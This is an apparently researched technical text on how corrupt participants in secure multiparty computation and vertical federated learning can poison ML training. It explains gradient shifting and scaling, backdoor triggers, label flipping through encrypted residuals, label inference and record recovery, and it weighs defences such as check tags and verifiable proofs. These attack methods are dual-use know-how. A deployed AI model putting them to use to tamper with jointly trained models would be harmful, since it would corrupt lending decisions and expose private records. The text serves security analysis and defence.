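In *gradient shifting*, the corrupt server adds an error $v_i$ to the product in step 4, so that the gradient for that weight becomes $F x_i + v_i$. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the retailer's server shifts the gradient $g$ of one weight by −0.05 in every step. The update is then

$$w \leftarrow w - 0.1\,(g - 0.05) = w - 0.1\,g + 0.005$$

After 100 steps, the weight is 0.5 too high, unless the honest gradients pull it back. They would for a column such as monthly spending, because a wrong weight there increases the prediction errors for all customers. But a column that records an unusual combination, such as a gift card and a packet of seeds, is 0 for almost everyone, so $F x_i$ is also 0 for them and nothing counteracts the drift. The corner pixel in the handwritten-digit experiment was vulnerable for the same reason.

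For a customer who bought both items, adding 0.5 to the score raises a repayment probability from 30% to 41%. After 1,000 steps the added amount is 5, and the probability is 98%. Predictions for customers who did not buy the items don't change. The retailer has no labels to falsify, but this attack requires only a server and knowledge of which column to push.

*Gradient scaling* uses step 2. A corrupt server can scale the gradient indirectly by changing $P$, because $F$ depends on $P$ and is a factor in every entry of the gradient. If the servers compute the sigmoid as written above, the final division is a multiplication by a reciprocal, so the corrupt server can add a constant to $P$. Suppose a customer repaid and the model puts the probability of repayment at 0.7, so that $F$ is −0.3. If the server adds 1,000, $F$ becomes 999.7, and the gradient is almost exactly 1,000 times the customer's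 record. The sign of the constant determines the direction of the update regardless of the label, which the server cannot see. With a positive constant, the model always learns to expect a default from customers like this one.

Some systems avoid the exponential function by approximating the sigmoid with three straight lines: 0 for scores below −½, the score plus ½ in the middle, and 1 above ½. The servers choose the line by comparing the secret score with −½ and ½. Each comparison produces one secret bit, which the corrupt server can flip by introducing an error in the last operation. It doesn't know the result of the comparison, but it can ensure that the score is far above ½ by adding a huge number to it in step 1. The flipped bit then makes the servers use the middle line, which returns a huge number instead of a probability.

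*Gradient zeroing* removes a record from a training step. Jagielski and colleagues do not know how to do this in logistic regression, because $P$ would have to equal the secret label. It is possible in neural networks whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. Adding a large negative error to the input of every such unit makes them all return 0, so nearly the whole gradient vanishes.

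### A simulated cheat

Jagielski and colleagues tried these methods on four datasets: Fashion-MNIST, US census records, Purchase (shopping histories) and Texas (hospital stays). They wrote a program that trains models without secret sharing but uses the same approximations as MPC, and that lets an attacker insert errors where a corrupt server could. They averaged their poisoning results over ten runs.

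The main obstacle was that the weights are secret, so a server that holds shares cannot read the current model and compute the gradient that would corrupt it, as an attacker in federated learning can. For logistic regression, Jagielski and colleagues solved this by training a reference model on separate data of the same kind. They computed a poisoned gradient for the reference model and added it to the gradients of the secret one. The backdoor was meant to change the predicted class of any input whose first feature was 1. It worked on at least 99.96% of the test examples with this trigger in each of the three datasets on which they tried it. Attacks on five randomly chosen test examples always succeeded. On average, accuracy fell by no more than 2.3 percentage points in any of these experiments.

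The method fails for neural networks because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. For instance, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the predictions unchanged. A gradient from the reference network would therefore change the wrong weights. Jagielski and colleagues instead took over a single unit, regardless of its previous role. They shifted its incoming weights until it responded strongly to the trigger and hardly at all to ordinary data, then strengthened its connection to the class they wanted. The backdoor in these two-layer networks succeeded almost every time, and accuracy fell by at most 4 points.

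A corrupt server can also help a data owner who has submitted false labels. In one experiment, the attacker wanted to change the predictions for five test examples and added between two and ten mislabelled records for each. These records alone were too few to do much damage, so the server scaled up their gradients. The table compares the results when the servers were honest and when one cheated.

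| Model and dataset | Attack success, honest servers | Attack success, cheating server | Accuracy, honest servers | Accuracy, cheating server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Texas | 8% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Logistic regression, Purchase | 0% | 72% | 70% | 69% |
| Neural network, Texas | 28% | 94% | 58% | 56% |
| Neural network, Purchase | 36% | 90% | 54% | 41% |
| Neural network, Fashion-MNIST | 36% | 52% | 86% | 75% |

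The attack is stealthy in the first three rows. In the last two, the loss of 11 or 13 points of accuracy might arouse suspicion, but only if the participants had some idea of what accuracy to expect.

### Privacy fails as well

Passive security's privacy guarantee also depends on the servers following the protocol, so it would be a mistake to choose passive security because it at least keeps the data private. Jagielski and colleagues used gradient scaling to break that guarantee.

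Their first aim was *membership inference*, in which an attacker works out whether a certain record was in the training data. For a model trained on hospital patients, this may reveal that someone was ill. Mislabelled and other unusual records are the easiest to recognise, because the model has to memorise them. The corrupt server therefore scales the gradient of an ordinary record so that the model learns it as though it had the wrong label. After training, the attacker looks for traces of this in the model's predictions.

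For logistic regression on the Texas data, this raised the share of members correctly identified from 3.0% to 76.0%, with 0.1% of non-members wrongly identified as members. The effect varied widely, and for a neural network on Fashion-MNIST the share rose only from 0.2% to 2.3%. To find out about a particular person, the attacker also has to know when that person's record comes up in training.

The other attack recovers whole records. In logistic regression, the gradient for one customer is a multiple of that customer's features, as step 4 shows. In the last batch of training, the corrupt server multiplies one record's gradient by 10,000, so that it outweighs everything the model has learned. Whoever receives the finished model can then read the record off the weights. Jagielski and colleagues recovered pictures of clothes this way. The average error per pixel was 1.7% of the brightness range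 for logistic regression and 3.6% for neural networks.

Everyone would notice this attack, because the model's accuracy falls to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, but by then the attacker has the record. A participant who cares more about one patient file than about the joint model, or who expects to be able to blame a software fault, might still carry it out.

A cheating server can also target one participant. In a simulation with census data from five US states, the server scaled the gradients of all Californian records towards a fixed answer. A neural network's accuracy fell by 7.2 points for California and by an average of 2.7 points for the other states. Zeroing the gradients was less selective, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points for California and 2.9 points for the others.

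### How far the simulation carries over

Jagielski and colleagues attacked a simulator rather than a running MPC system. The simulator used floating-point numbers, whereas MPC protocols represent fractions as whole numbers and round after multiplying. They expect this to make little difference, and note that the rounding steps may create additional ways to attack. Their models were also small, as is usual in research on MPC training.

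A larger difference between the experiments and the loan project is what the attacker knows. In the Texas and Purchase experiments, the attacker had 20,000 labelled records of its own to train the reference model. The retailer has neither the labels nor the bank's columns, so it could not build such a model from its own records. But an attacker needs no reference model to push the weight of a rare purchase, and needs little more than a trigger and the averages of some ordinary data to take over a single unit.

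The simulation also has a forerunner in an attack by Escudero, another of the 2025 paper's four authors, and colleagues. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, that attack planted the backdoor in a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. The newer experiments show the same danger in logistic regression and neural networks.

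These results undermine the argument that companies won't cheat because bad test results would expose them and damage their reputations. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because a company must alter the program on its server to cheat, and an employee may talk or an auditor may compare the program with the agreed version. Projects that rely on this should arrange for such audits in advance. Concern for reputation still won't deter an intruder who breaks into an honest company's server, and that company won't know that its server is cheating.

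### Check tags

Active security makes the errors detectable. *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data* (Filienko, De Cock and Pentyala, 2026) describes the usual method, which gives every secret value a *check tag*, called a message authentication code in cryptography. In the simplest form, the tag is the value multiplied by a secret key. The whole computation uses one key, which no server knows because the servers hold it in shares, as they do the values and tags.

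A small example works modulo 101. The modulus should be prime because, modulo 100, an error of 50 would leave the tag unchanged whenever the key is even. Suppose the shared value is 35 and the key is 37. The tag is 37 × 35 = 1,295, which is 83 modulo 101. When the three servers reveal the value, each multiplies the announced number by its piece of the key and subtracts the result from its piece of the tag. If the announced number is right, the three results add up to 0 modulo 101.

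| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 40 | 51 | 45 | 35 |
| Key | 12 | 90 | 36 | 37 |
| Tag | 60 | 71 | 53 | 83 |
| Check if the announced value is 35 | 44 | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Check if the announced value is 55 | 6 | 70 | 93 | 68 |

In the last row, the retailer's server has added 20 to its piece of the value. To pass the check, it would also have to add 37 × 20, which is 33 modulo 101, to its piece of the tag. It does not have the 37, so it has to guess, with one chance in 101 of being right. The servers must use commitments to fix their results before they see each other's. Otherwise, the last one to announce could pick the number that makes the total 0.

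Real systems use far larger numbers. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) attaches three independent tags to each value and works modulo $2^{61}-1$. It puts the chance that an error goes undetected at about one in $2^{148}$, even over four billion batches of checks.

The servers can work out a tag for each new value during the computation. The tag of a sum is the sum of the tags. Multiplication with a Beaver triple only adds shared values and multiplies them by public numbers, so the servers can work out a product's tag from the tags of the triple. The same check catches the server that announced 42 instead of 41 in the earlier example, because the resulting public number does not match its tag. The servers can postpone the checks and do many at once, as long as they finish before they reveal the model.

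All this requires correct triples with valid tags, which the servers must produce without trusting each other. They usually do so in advance, in a *preprocessing* or offline phase that does not depend on the data. The SPDZ protocol popularized this method. According to *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025), successors such as MASCOT and Overdrive mainly improved the preprocessing.

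A false sales record still gets a valid tag, because the tag protects a value only from the moment its owner hands it over.

### How many servers may cheat

An actively secure protocol tolerates corrupt servers only up to a certain number, called its *corruption threshold*. If more servers are corrupt, it guarantees neither correctness nor privacy. Faisal and colleagues distinguish protocols with an *honest majority*, where the attacker controls fewer than half of the servers, from protocols that withstand a *dishonest majority*. Active security against a dishonest majority generally requires the most computation and communication.

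The bank and the retailer cannot have an honest majority by themselves, since one corrupt server out of two is half. They can use a protocol for a dishonest majority, in which each company has to trust only its own server. Or they can bring in the outside company that runs server 3 and use a faster protocol that tolerates one corrupt server out of three. The bank then has to trust the outside company not to conspire with the retailer. If the retailer chose that company and pays it, the bank should be wary of the faster protocol.

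Adding a fourth server further reduces the overhead of active security. *Fantastic Four* presents a protocol for four servers, with at most one corrupt, and reports roughly the same performance as an efficient passively secure protocol for three. The protocol needs no tags because the servers hold overlapping pieces, so two of them can compute every message that a third needs. One sends the message, the other sends a short fingerprint of it, and the receiver checks that they match. The practical difficulty is finding four organisations of which no two would collude.

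### Stopping, or finishing anyway

When a check fails, the servers usually stop. This guarantee is called *security with abort*, and SPDZ offers nothing stronger, according to *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025). The bank will not receive a corrupted model, but it may not receive any model, because a retailer that wants to end the project can do so by sending one wrong number.

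The bank may not be able to prove who cheated either. With two servers, an honest bank knows that the retailer's server failed the check, but the retailer can make the same claim about the bank's server. With three, the honest servers may be unable to identify the cheater. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish two stronger guarantees. Under *complete identifiability*, the honest servers always agree on who cheated. Under *robustness*, also known as *guaranteed output*, the protocol delivers the correct result whatever the corrupt servers do.

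Their own protocol provides both, even if all but two of the servers are corrupt. Each server commits to its shares, so the others can verify an accusation of cheating. A third party then releases a key that lets the honest servers recover the cheat's shares from encrypted copies and continue without restarting. The servers must trust this third party to follow the protocol, although active security was supposed to remove the need for such trust. *Fantastic Four* also has a four-server variant that always finishes without revealing the data to anyone. Earlier protocols that always finished did so by identifying an honest server and giving it the whole computation, including the data.

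For most joint training projects, security with abort is probably enough, because a failed run only wastes some computing time, while a wrong model can cost the bank money for years. Guaranteed output is easier to justify if training takes weeks or if one participant would profit from endless delay. Identifying the cheat matters even when the run fails, because contract penalties are of little use if nobody knows who broke the contract.

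### What active security costs in training

Chaudhari and colleagues measured time and communication in their 2022 experiment with handwritten ones and sevens. The table gives both for one epoch, a single pass through the training data.

| Servers | Security | Seconds per epoch | Gigabytes exchanged per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Passive | 151.84 | 65.64 |
| Three | Passive | 2.63 | 0.35 |
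| Three | Active | 32.54 | 2.32 |
| Four | Active | 5.28 | 0.66 |

With three servers, active security took twelve times as long as passive security. Adding a fourth server reduced this to twice as long. The passively secure protocol for two servers was by far the slowest, because it works without an honest majority. The number of servers and how many may be corrupt can therefore affect the running time more than the choice between passive and active security.

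Newer figures for actively secure gradient descent are scarce, partly because recent training systems such as those of Magara and colleagues and Jin and colleagues offer only passive security. In 2026, however, Filienko and colleagues compared active and passive security in a system that lets hospitals train a generator of synthetic gene-activity data for researchers. With three servers, the actively secure version took 30 to 60 times as long as the passively secure one. The servers sort values into bins, count combinations and add noise, but do not compute gradients, so the ratio for a neural network may be different.

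In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026), vehicles train a model locally, and servers use MPC only to combine the updates. A protocol descended from SPDZ that withstands a dishonest majority generated more than 285 gigabytes of preprocessing data. An actively secure protocol with an honest majority had moderate overhead, and a passively secure one finished in under 30 seconds when the vehicles created the secret shares themselves. The preprocessing could run while the vehicles are parked.

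### Figures that do not measure training

Many of the more encouraging figures are for prediction, where the servers run a finished model once, rather than training, where they adjust it thousands of times. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports actively secure predictions with the language models BERT and GPT-2 that are at least as fast as those of leading passively secure systems. This comparison covers only the online phase, after preprocessing. Xue and colleagues use a performance model to estimate that active security makes predictions 2.5 to 3.5 times slower in their design, but the design relies on a trusted hardware module in each server.

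Faisal and colleagues' system also covers predictions but not training. It can run the same program unchanged under any of its protocols, so participants could measure the overhead that active security would add to their predictions.

*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) covers how to prove, computing on secret shares, that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's prediction. With two servers running the MP-SPDZ library, switching from passive to active security increased the online time from 183 to 586 seconds and the communication from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. A passively secure program written specifically for the task needed only 4.3 seconds, so measurements from general-purpose software may overstate the overhead that active security requires.

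### Paying for part of the protection

Whether the extra training time matters depends on the size of the model. Chaudhari and colleagues write that training usually takes at least ten epochs. At their speeds, ten epochs of the logistic regression take 26 seconds with three servers and passive security, and about five and a half minutes with three servers and active security. Ten epochs of their network with three hidden layers take about 1.6 hours with three servers and passive security, and 3.9 hours with four servers and active security, which is an acceptable wait for a bank that will use its model for a year.

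The same may be true of the hospitals' network for rare cells, which Magara and colleagues trained in about 1,200 seconds. If active security made this twelve times slower, as it did for the logistic regression with three servers, training would take about four hours. This is a crude extrapolation from a simpler model, but it suggests that the slowdown is a weak reason to choose passive security for small models. It is a serious objection to active security for large networks, which are already very slow to train on shares.

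Jagielski and colleagues considered a compromise for such cases, in which the servers could use an actively secure protocol only for the sigmoid or its multiclass equivalent. That step accounts for less than 1% of the computing time in one system they cite. This would stop gradient scaling, and therefore the membership inference and amplified poisoning that rely on it. It would not stop gradient shifting, which needs only the ordinary multiplications in step 4, so the backdoors would still work.

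Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the servers might defend against shifting by checking a random sample of the multiplications. If they check a fraction $\alpha$ and the attacker has falsified $p$ multiplications, the attacker escapes detection with probability $(1-\alpha)^p$. The attacks on Fashion-MNIST falsified about 1.5 million multiplications. Checking one in 50,000 would catch about 30 of the errors on average, and the chance of missing them all would be about one in ten trillion. But an attacker could probably manage with far fewer errors by making each of them larger. Jagielski and colleagues also don't know how to build such a protocol, because the attacker must not find out in advance which multiplications the other servers will check, and the obvious ways of hiding this save no time.

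## Training under encryption when organisations hold different columns

The bank and the retailer can exchange encrypted intermediate results instead of putting their tables into secret shares, while a coordinator holds the decryption key. Hardy and colleagues worked out the procedure for logistic regression, from matching the customers to computing the final weights. Each company does part of the calculation alone, on ciphertexts it cannot read, which lets a dishonest company change the model.

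### Matching the customers

Before training, the companies must work out which of their rows belong to the same people. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, vertical systems do this with *private set intersection*, which finds the identifiers that two lists have in common without revealing the others. In one common method, each company converts its customers' identifiers into large numbers and raises them to a secret power. The companies exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. The order of the powers doesn't matter, so a customer on both lists gets the same number from both companies, while everyone else's number looks random.

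This works if both companies store the same identifier in the same form. Names and addresses contain typing errors, and Hardy and colleagues cite a census operation in which exact matching would have missed 25% of the true matches, so they match records approximately. Each company cuts a customer's name, date of birth and other details into short overlapping pieces, and each piece switches on certain bits in a long code. "Clara" becomes cl, la, ar and ra, and "Klara" becomes kl, la, ar and ra. The names share three of their four pieces, so their similarity is 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A matching surname and date of birth would raise it further.

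The coordinator receives only the codes, compares each of the bank's with each of the retailer's, and pairs the most similar. It then tells each company how to order its rows and sends both an encrypted flag for every row, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The companies can train on the matches without learning which customers they share. However, the company with the longer list does learn that the rows left over at the end have no match.

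A wrong match combines one person's income with another person's shopping. To measure the effect of such errors, Hardy and colleagues took a public dataset of about 160,000 borrowers, gave them invented names and dates of birth with typing errors, and split the columns between two parties. The matching linked about 1% of the people wrongly. The resulting model's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of that of a logistic regression trained on perfectly matched data.

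Hardy and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. They treat wrong matches as swaps, in which two customers exchange their retail columns. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights that correct matching would have produced and $\hat\theta$ the weights actually learned. If there are $T$ swaps among $n$ customers, then under certain conditions on the data

$$\frac{\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|}{\|\theta^*\|}\;\le\;\frac{\xi\,T^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{\sqrt{\xi}}{4\,\|\theta^*\|\,X}\,\rho\right)$$

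Here $\xi$ measures how much the swapped records differ, $X$ is the length of the longest record, and $\rho$ is the share of swaps between customers with different labels. Those swaps do the most harm because, in this version of logistic regression, the labels affect training only through a sum in which each customer's record is added if the loan was repaid and subtracted if it was not. A swap between two customers who both repaid leaves that sum unchanged.

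The guarantee is weak because it depends on the square of $T$. If 1% of 160,000 customers have the wrong retail columns, there are at least 800 swaps, so $T^2/n$ is at least 4. The guarantee then does not rule out a complete change in the weights unless the swapped records are very similar. The experiment is better evidence than the guarantee that a few accidental errors are harmless.

Neither result covers deliberate mismatches. The retailer can ignore the order the coordinator gives it and put its purchase records in the wrong order. It can also submit codes for people on a marketing list who have never shopped there, and make up their purchases. The coordinator will report these people as genuine matches if they are customers of the bank. Private set intersection has the same weakness, because it shows only that both companies entered the same identifier. The coordinator could also exclude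 any customer from the training by setting a flag to 0, because nobody else can read the flags.

### A polynomial in place of the logistic function

The labels are now +1 for a repaid loan and −1 for a default. For a customer with score $z$ and label $y$, logistic regression tries to reduce the loss $\log(1+e^{-yz})$. An additively homomorphic scheme cannot compute the exponential of an encrypted number, so Hardy and colleagues use a polynomial instead:

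$$\log(1+e^{-yz})\;\approx\;\log 2-\tfrac12\,yz+\tfrac18\,z^2$$

The gradient for the weight of feature $i$ is then $(\tfrac14 z-\tfrac12 y)\,x_i$. The expression in brackets, the *residual*, replaces the prediction error $F$ in the earlier description of logistic regression. The score is the sum of two partial scores, one from the bank's columns and one from the retailer's, so each company can compute its own part and add it under encryption.

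The polynomial stops at $z^2$ because the third-order version is identical, the fourth- and fifth-order versions can become negative and are useless for minimising a loss, and the sixth-order version requires too much computation on ciphertexts.

The approximation is good for small scores. For a score of 0.8 and a label of +1, the exact residual is −0.31 and the polynomial gives −0.30. For a score of 4, the exact residual is −0.02, but the polynomial gives +0.5, so training would lower the score of a customer the model already classifies correctly. Hardy and colleagues rescale the columns to limit this problem. On nine datasets, the polynomial changed accuracy and another standard measure of performance by at most 1.8 points.

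### One customer, step by step

For a customer who repaid, the bank's only feature has a value of 2 and a weight of 0.1, and the retailer's only feature has a value of 3 and a weight of 0.2. The score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.8.

1. The coordinator sends the current weights to the bank, which picks the rows for the next batch and passes the weights and the choice of rows on to the retailer.
2. The bank takes a quarter of its partial score, 0.05, and subtracts half the label. It sends the result to the retailer as E(−0.45).
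3. The retailer adds a quarter of its own partial score, 0.15, and gets E(−0.3). This is the encrypted residual, since 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.3. It multiplies the residual by its feature to get its gradient, E(−0.9), and sends both ciphertexts to the bank.
4. The bank multiplies E(−0.3) by its own feature to get E(−0.6), and sends the two encrypted gradients to the coordinator.
5. The coordinator decrypts −0.6 and −0.9 and updates the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, they rise to 0.16 and 0.29.

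In a real batch, the companies add up the encrypted gradients of many customers before the coordinator decrypts anything. They also multiply their contributions by the encrypted flags, so unmatched rows add 0. The table shows what each participant can read.

| | Bank | Retailer | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's columns and labels | Yes | No | No |
| Retailer's columns | No | Yes | No |
| Which rows match | Encrypted | Encrypted | Yes |
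| Which rows are in the batch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Residuals | Encrypted | Encrypted | Never receives them |
| Gradients and weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss on rows kept aside for testing | No | Encrypted | Yes |

The companies hold the encrypted residuals but don't share them with the coordinator, which has the only key. If the retailer and the coordinator colluded, they could decrypt the residuals and work out who defaulted. Hardy and colleagues assume this does not happen.

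The coordinator also sees the gradients and the whole model. In *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021) describe a more private arrangement, which they consider typical of real projects. Each company keeps its weights private and masks its encrypted gradient before a third party decrypts it. For example, if the retailer adds 5.2 to its gradient of −0.9, the third party decrypts and returns 4.3, and the retailer subtracts 5.2 to recover −0.9.

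Hardy and colleagues estimate that encryption makes training about a hundred times slower. For a million rows and 100 features, the companies exchange about a gigabyte of ciphertexts per epoch, and an epoch takes hours.

### Flipping a label that nobody has read

Suppose that in step 3 the retailer adds an encrypted 1 to the residual, which anyone with the public key can do. E(−0.3) becomes E(0.7), and 0.7 is the residual this customer would have had after defaulting (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5). The retailer has turned a repaid loan into a default without reading the score, the label or the residual, and the bank cannot distinguish the altered ciphertext from an unaltered one. This works for any score, because changing $y$ from +1 to −1 always adds 1 to the residual.

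The retailer in the loan project wants more approvals, so it would subtract 1 from the residuals of customers who bought the gift card and the seeds. This gives each customer who defaulted the residual of one who repaid. If the customer did repay, the residual of −0.3 becomes −1.3, which pushes the weights further in the direction the retailer wants. The retailer doesn't need to know the labels because there are only two possible outcomes. A corrupt server exploits the same property when it adds errors to secret-shared products.

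The alteration affects different weights depending on who makes it and when. In Hardy and colleagues' protocol, the retailer completes the residual and returns it to the bank. If it returns E(0.7), both gradients change, to 1.4 for the bank's weight and 2.1 for the retailer's. If it returns the correct E(−0.3) and uses E(0.7) only for its own gradient, only the retailer's weight gets the wrong update. In Liu, Zou and colleagues' protocol, the bank completes the residuals and sends them out, so the retailer can alter only the copy it receives, which directly changes only its own weights. The bank could change everybody's weights by sending out false residuals, but falsifying the labels would be simpler.

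A retailer that can change only its own weights can still plant a backdoor, because the trigger is in its own columns.

The retailer can also tamper with rows that do not match. Their correct residual is 0, so adding an encrypted 1 combines two unrelated people's data into one training example. A more careful retailer would instead add the encrypted flag, which it already has. This flips the label of a genuine match and leaves every other row unchanged, even though the retailer doesn't know which rows match.

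In Hardy and colleagues' protocol, the coordinator checks quality by tracking the loss on rows set aside for testing, and ends training when the loss stops falling. But the retailer assembles this encrypted loss from both companies' contributions and could alter it in the same way.

### Recovering labels from averages

A retailer that knows the labels can choose its targets better. Hardy and colleagues noticed that the gradient reveals a customer's label if that customer is the only match in a batch. Liu, Zou and colleagues later showed that even much larger batches don't hide the labels, even if the retailer sees only the average gradients for its own weights.

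Suppose a batch has two customers and the retailer has two columns, with the values 1 and 2 for the first customer and 3 and 1 for the second. It receives the average gradients 0.9 and 0.05. If the unknown residuals are $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

$$\frac{1\,r_1+3\,r_2}{2}=0.9,\qquad \frac{2\,r_1+1\,r_2}{2}=0.05$$

The only solution is $r_1=-0.3$ and $r_2=0.7$, which the retailer has found while following the protocol. As long as the scores are not too large for the polynomial, a negative residual means the customer repaid and a positive one means the customer defaulted.

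The same reasoning applies to a neural network with several classes. The residual has one entry per class, and only the entry for the true class is negative. If the last layer of the retailer's local model has $M$ inputs, the retailer gets $M$ equations per class for the $B$ customers in the batch. Liu, Zou and colleagues prove that it can recover every label if $B$ is no larger than the rank of the matrix of these inputs, which is the largest number of customers whose inputs are linearly independent. The rank cannot exceed $M$. For two datasets, they used a network with 32 such inputs, so the guarantee there covers batches of at most 32 customers.

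Larger batches give more unknowns than equations, but the attacker needs only the signs of the residuals. Liu, Zou and colleagues start with random guesses for the labels and the label holder's outputs, compute the gradient these would produce, and adjust the guesses until that gradient matches the real one. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. The table shows the share of labels recovered.

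| Batch size | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 512 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| 2,048 | 89.3% | 92.2% |

The attack needs no labelled examples. Two earlier attacks, which needed some, recovered at most 74.8% of the labels on CIFAR-10 with twelve labelled examples per category.

An attacker that has the labels can also flip classes in a multi-class network. It subtracts an encrypted 1 from the entry for the class it wants and adds an encrypted 1 to the entry for the true class.

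### Training one customer with another's residual

Liu, Zou and colleagues also found a way to plant a backdoor without recovering any labels. The attacker needs to know of a few training examples in the target class. For instance, a retailer might know that one of its employees has paid off a loan from the bank.

Whenever a customer with the trigger appears in a batch, the retailer picks a customer it knows has repaid and sends the bank that customer's output instead of the correct one. When the encrypted residuals come back, the retailer copies the known customer's residual, multiplies it by an amplification factor, and uses the result to train its local model on the customer with the trigger. The local model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of repayment. The retailer can also send random numbers as the output for customers with the trigger, so that the bank's side of the model does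 not learn their true labels.

The amplification factor controls the strength of the backdoor. If it is too large, the model fails at its ordinary task. At a factor of 10, both the ordinary task and the backdoor task worked well, and in some settings the attack success rate exceeded 90%. Liu, Zou and colleagues write that one known example is enough, though their experiments used ten.

Most of these experiments used data unlike the bank's and the retailer's. For the photographs and handwritten digits, Liu, Zou and colleagues cut each image in half and gave one half to each party. The two halves are the same kind of data and carry about the same amount of information, whereas a retailer's columns may add only a little to what the bank already knows. It is hard to tell how this difference affects the attack. A retailer with less useful columns may have less influence on ordinary predictions,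 but it can still increase the weight the model gives to a rare trigger. The CIFAR test set also contained only 20 images with the trigger, so each one changes the success rate by five percentage points.

Another of their datasets, NUS-WIDE, is a better stand-in. The label holder had 634 features describing each photograph, and the feature holder had 1,000 features describing its accompanying text. The trigger was a single text feature that occurs naturally in fewer than 1% of the examples, much like a rare combination of purchases.

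### Disguising the labels

As a defence, Liu, Zou and colleagues have the label holder train the model on disguised labels. Before the joint training, the label holder trains a small network that turns each true label into a mixture of classes, so a picture of a dog might be labelled half dog and half cat. It also trains a second network that turns the mixture back into the true label. Swapping the labels "dog" and "cat" would not be enough, because an attacker who knew the true label of one dog could identify all the other dogs. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 2,048.

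| Defence | Labels recovered | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 81.5% |
| Random noise in the gradients | 14.4% | 46.9% |
| Disguised labels | 24.7–29.7% | 80.3–80.6% |
| Disguised labels and coarser gradients | about 6% | 72.5–79.1% |

Disguised labels also reduced the backdoor's success about as much as noise did, with less loss of accuracy. The reason is less obvious here, because a customer with the trigger still gets the residual of a genuine member of the target class. The disguise may work because a precise mixture of classes is harder to imitate than a single class. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used a disguise that only swapped labels, the backdoor still succeeded.

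The defence is not designed to stop attackers who have their own labelled examples. An earlier attack that uses 40 labelled pictures recovered 69.8% of the labels without the defence and about 65% with it. This is a serious limitation for the loan project because a retailer that sells furniture on credit will know how some of its customers' loans turned out.

### Proving that the operation was the agreed one

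Disguising the labels makes an altered ciphertext less useful but does not reveal the alteration. Other cryptographic tools do reveal it. *Verifiable* homomorphic encryption requires whoever computes on the ciphertexts to prove that they performed the agreed operation. *Homomorphic authenticators* are signatures that anyone can combine in the same way as the signed data, so that the combined signature is valid only for the correct result.

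*Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) uses such signatures to check the central server's work in horizontal federated learning. Each participant masks its update and signs it. The server adds the masked updates, combines the signatures and returns both results. If the server has added anything of its own or left out a participant's update, the combined signature does not match the sum, and the participants discard the round.

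For a model with a million parameters, a participant needs 2.8 seconds to sign its update and about 10 milliseconds to check the result. Participants must round their updates before signing them. Rounding to four decimal places kept the usual accuracy, but rounding to two reduced accuracy on the CIFAR photographs from 79% to 10%.

This protects the participants from the server but not from each other, because a hospital can sign an update that it computed from false records.

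A vertical project would need a different proof, because the retailer does more than add up other people's numbers. The retailer would have to commit to its columns before training and prove at each step that it had added the right partial score and multiplied the residual by the right feature. Helen, the system for linear models that makes participants prove they are using the data they committed to, shows that proofs of this general kind can be practical. Such a proof would stop the retailer from adding an encrypted 1 or substituting another customer's residual.

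The retailer could still commit to a false column, and every proof would be valid because the agreed operations were carried out on that column. Suppose it enters −3 instead of 3 for the customer in the worked example. The score becomes 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.4, and the residual is 0.25 × (−0.4) − 0.5 = −0.6. The gradient for the retailer's weight is then −0.6 × (−3) = 1.8 instead of −0.9, so the weight falls when it should have risen.

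The proofs would still be useful. A retailer that can alter residuals in effect controls the labels. If it can only falsify its columns, it has to work with the bank's labels and use the same false values throughout training.

### What current designs leave open

Newer systems rely less on homomorphic encryption and more on secret sharing. *Guard-GBDT* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trains a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each internal node of a tree tests a condition on one column, such as whether monthly spending is below 200, and each leaf holds a number. A customer's score is the sum of the numbers in the leaves the customer reaches.

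Two companies use secret shares to hold the customers' prediction errors, the numbers in the tree's leaves and the record of which customers reach which node. Each company keeps its columns, and the thresholds in questions about them, to itself. It works out every customer's answers to those questions on its own machine, then enters them into the joint computation as secret-shared zeros and ones. The system is up to twelve times as fast as earlier ones, and its accuracy is within one to two percentage points of ordinary training. Its security proof assumes that both companies follow the protocol, and the system needs a trusted third party to supply random numbers in advance.

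Without that assumption, the trick with the encrypted 1 works here too. The labels are 0 and 1, and a customer's error is the label minus the predicted probability. A company that adds 1 to its own share of the error has in effect changed a label of 0 to 1. The companies combine their shares in one calculation, so this changes the tree for both of them.

The retailer can also give inconsistent answers. It enters them once when the protocol compares all possible questions, and again when the chosen question divides the customers into two groups. The protocol does not check that the two sets agree, so the retailer could answer honestly to get its question chosen and then divide the customers as it likes. At prediction time, each company enters a 1 for every leaf that its own answers allow and a 0 for the others. If the retailer enters 5 instead of 1, the tree counts five times as much. An actively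 secure version would detect altered shares, but would still accept the 5 unless it also checked that every entry was 0 or 1.

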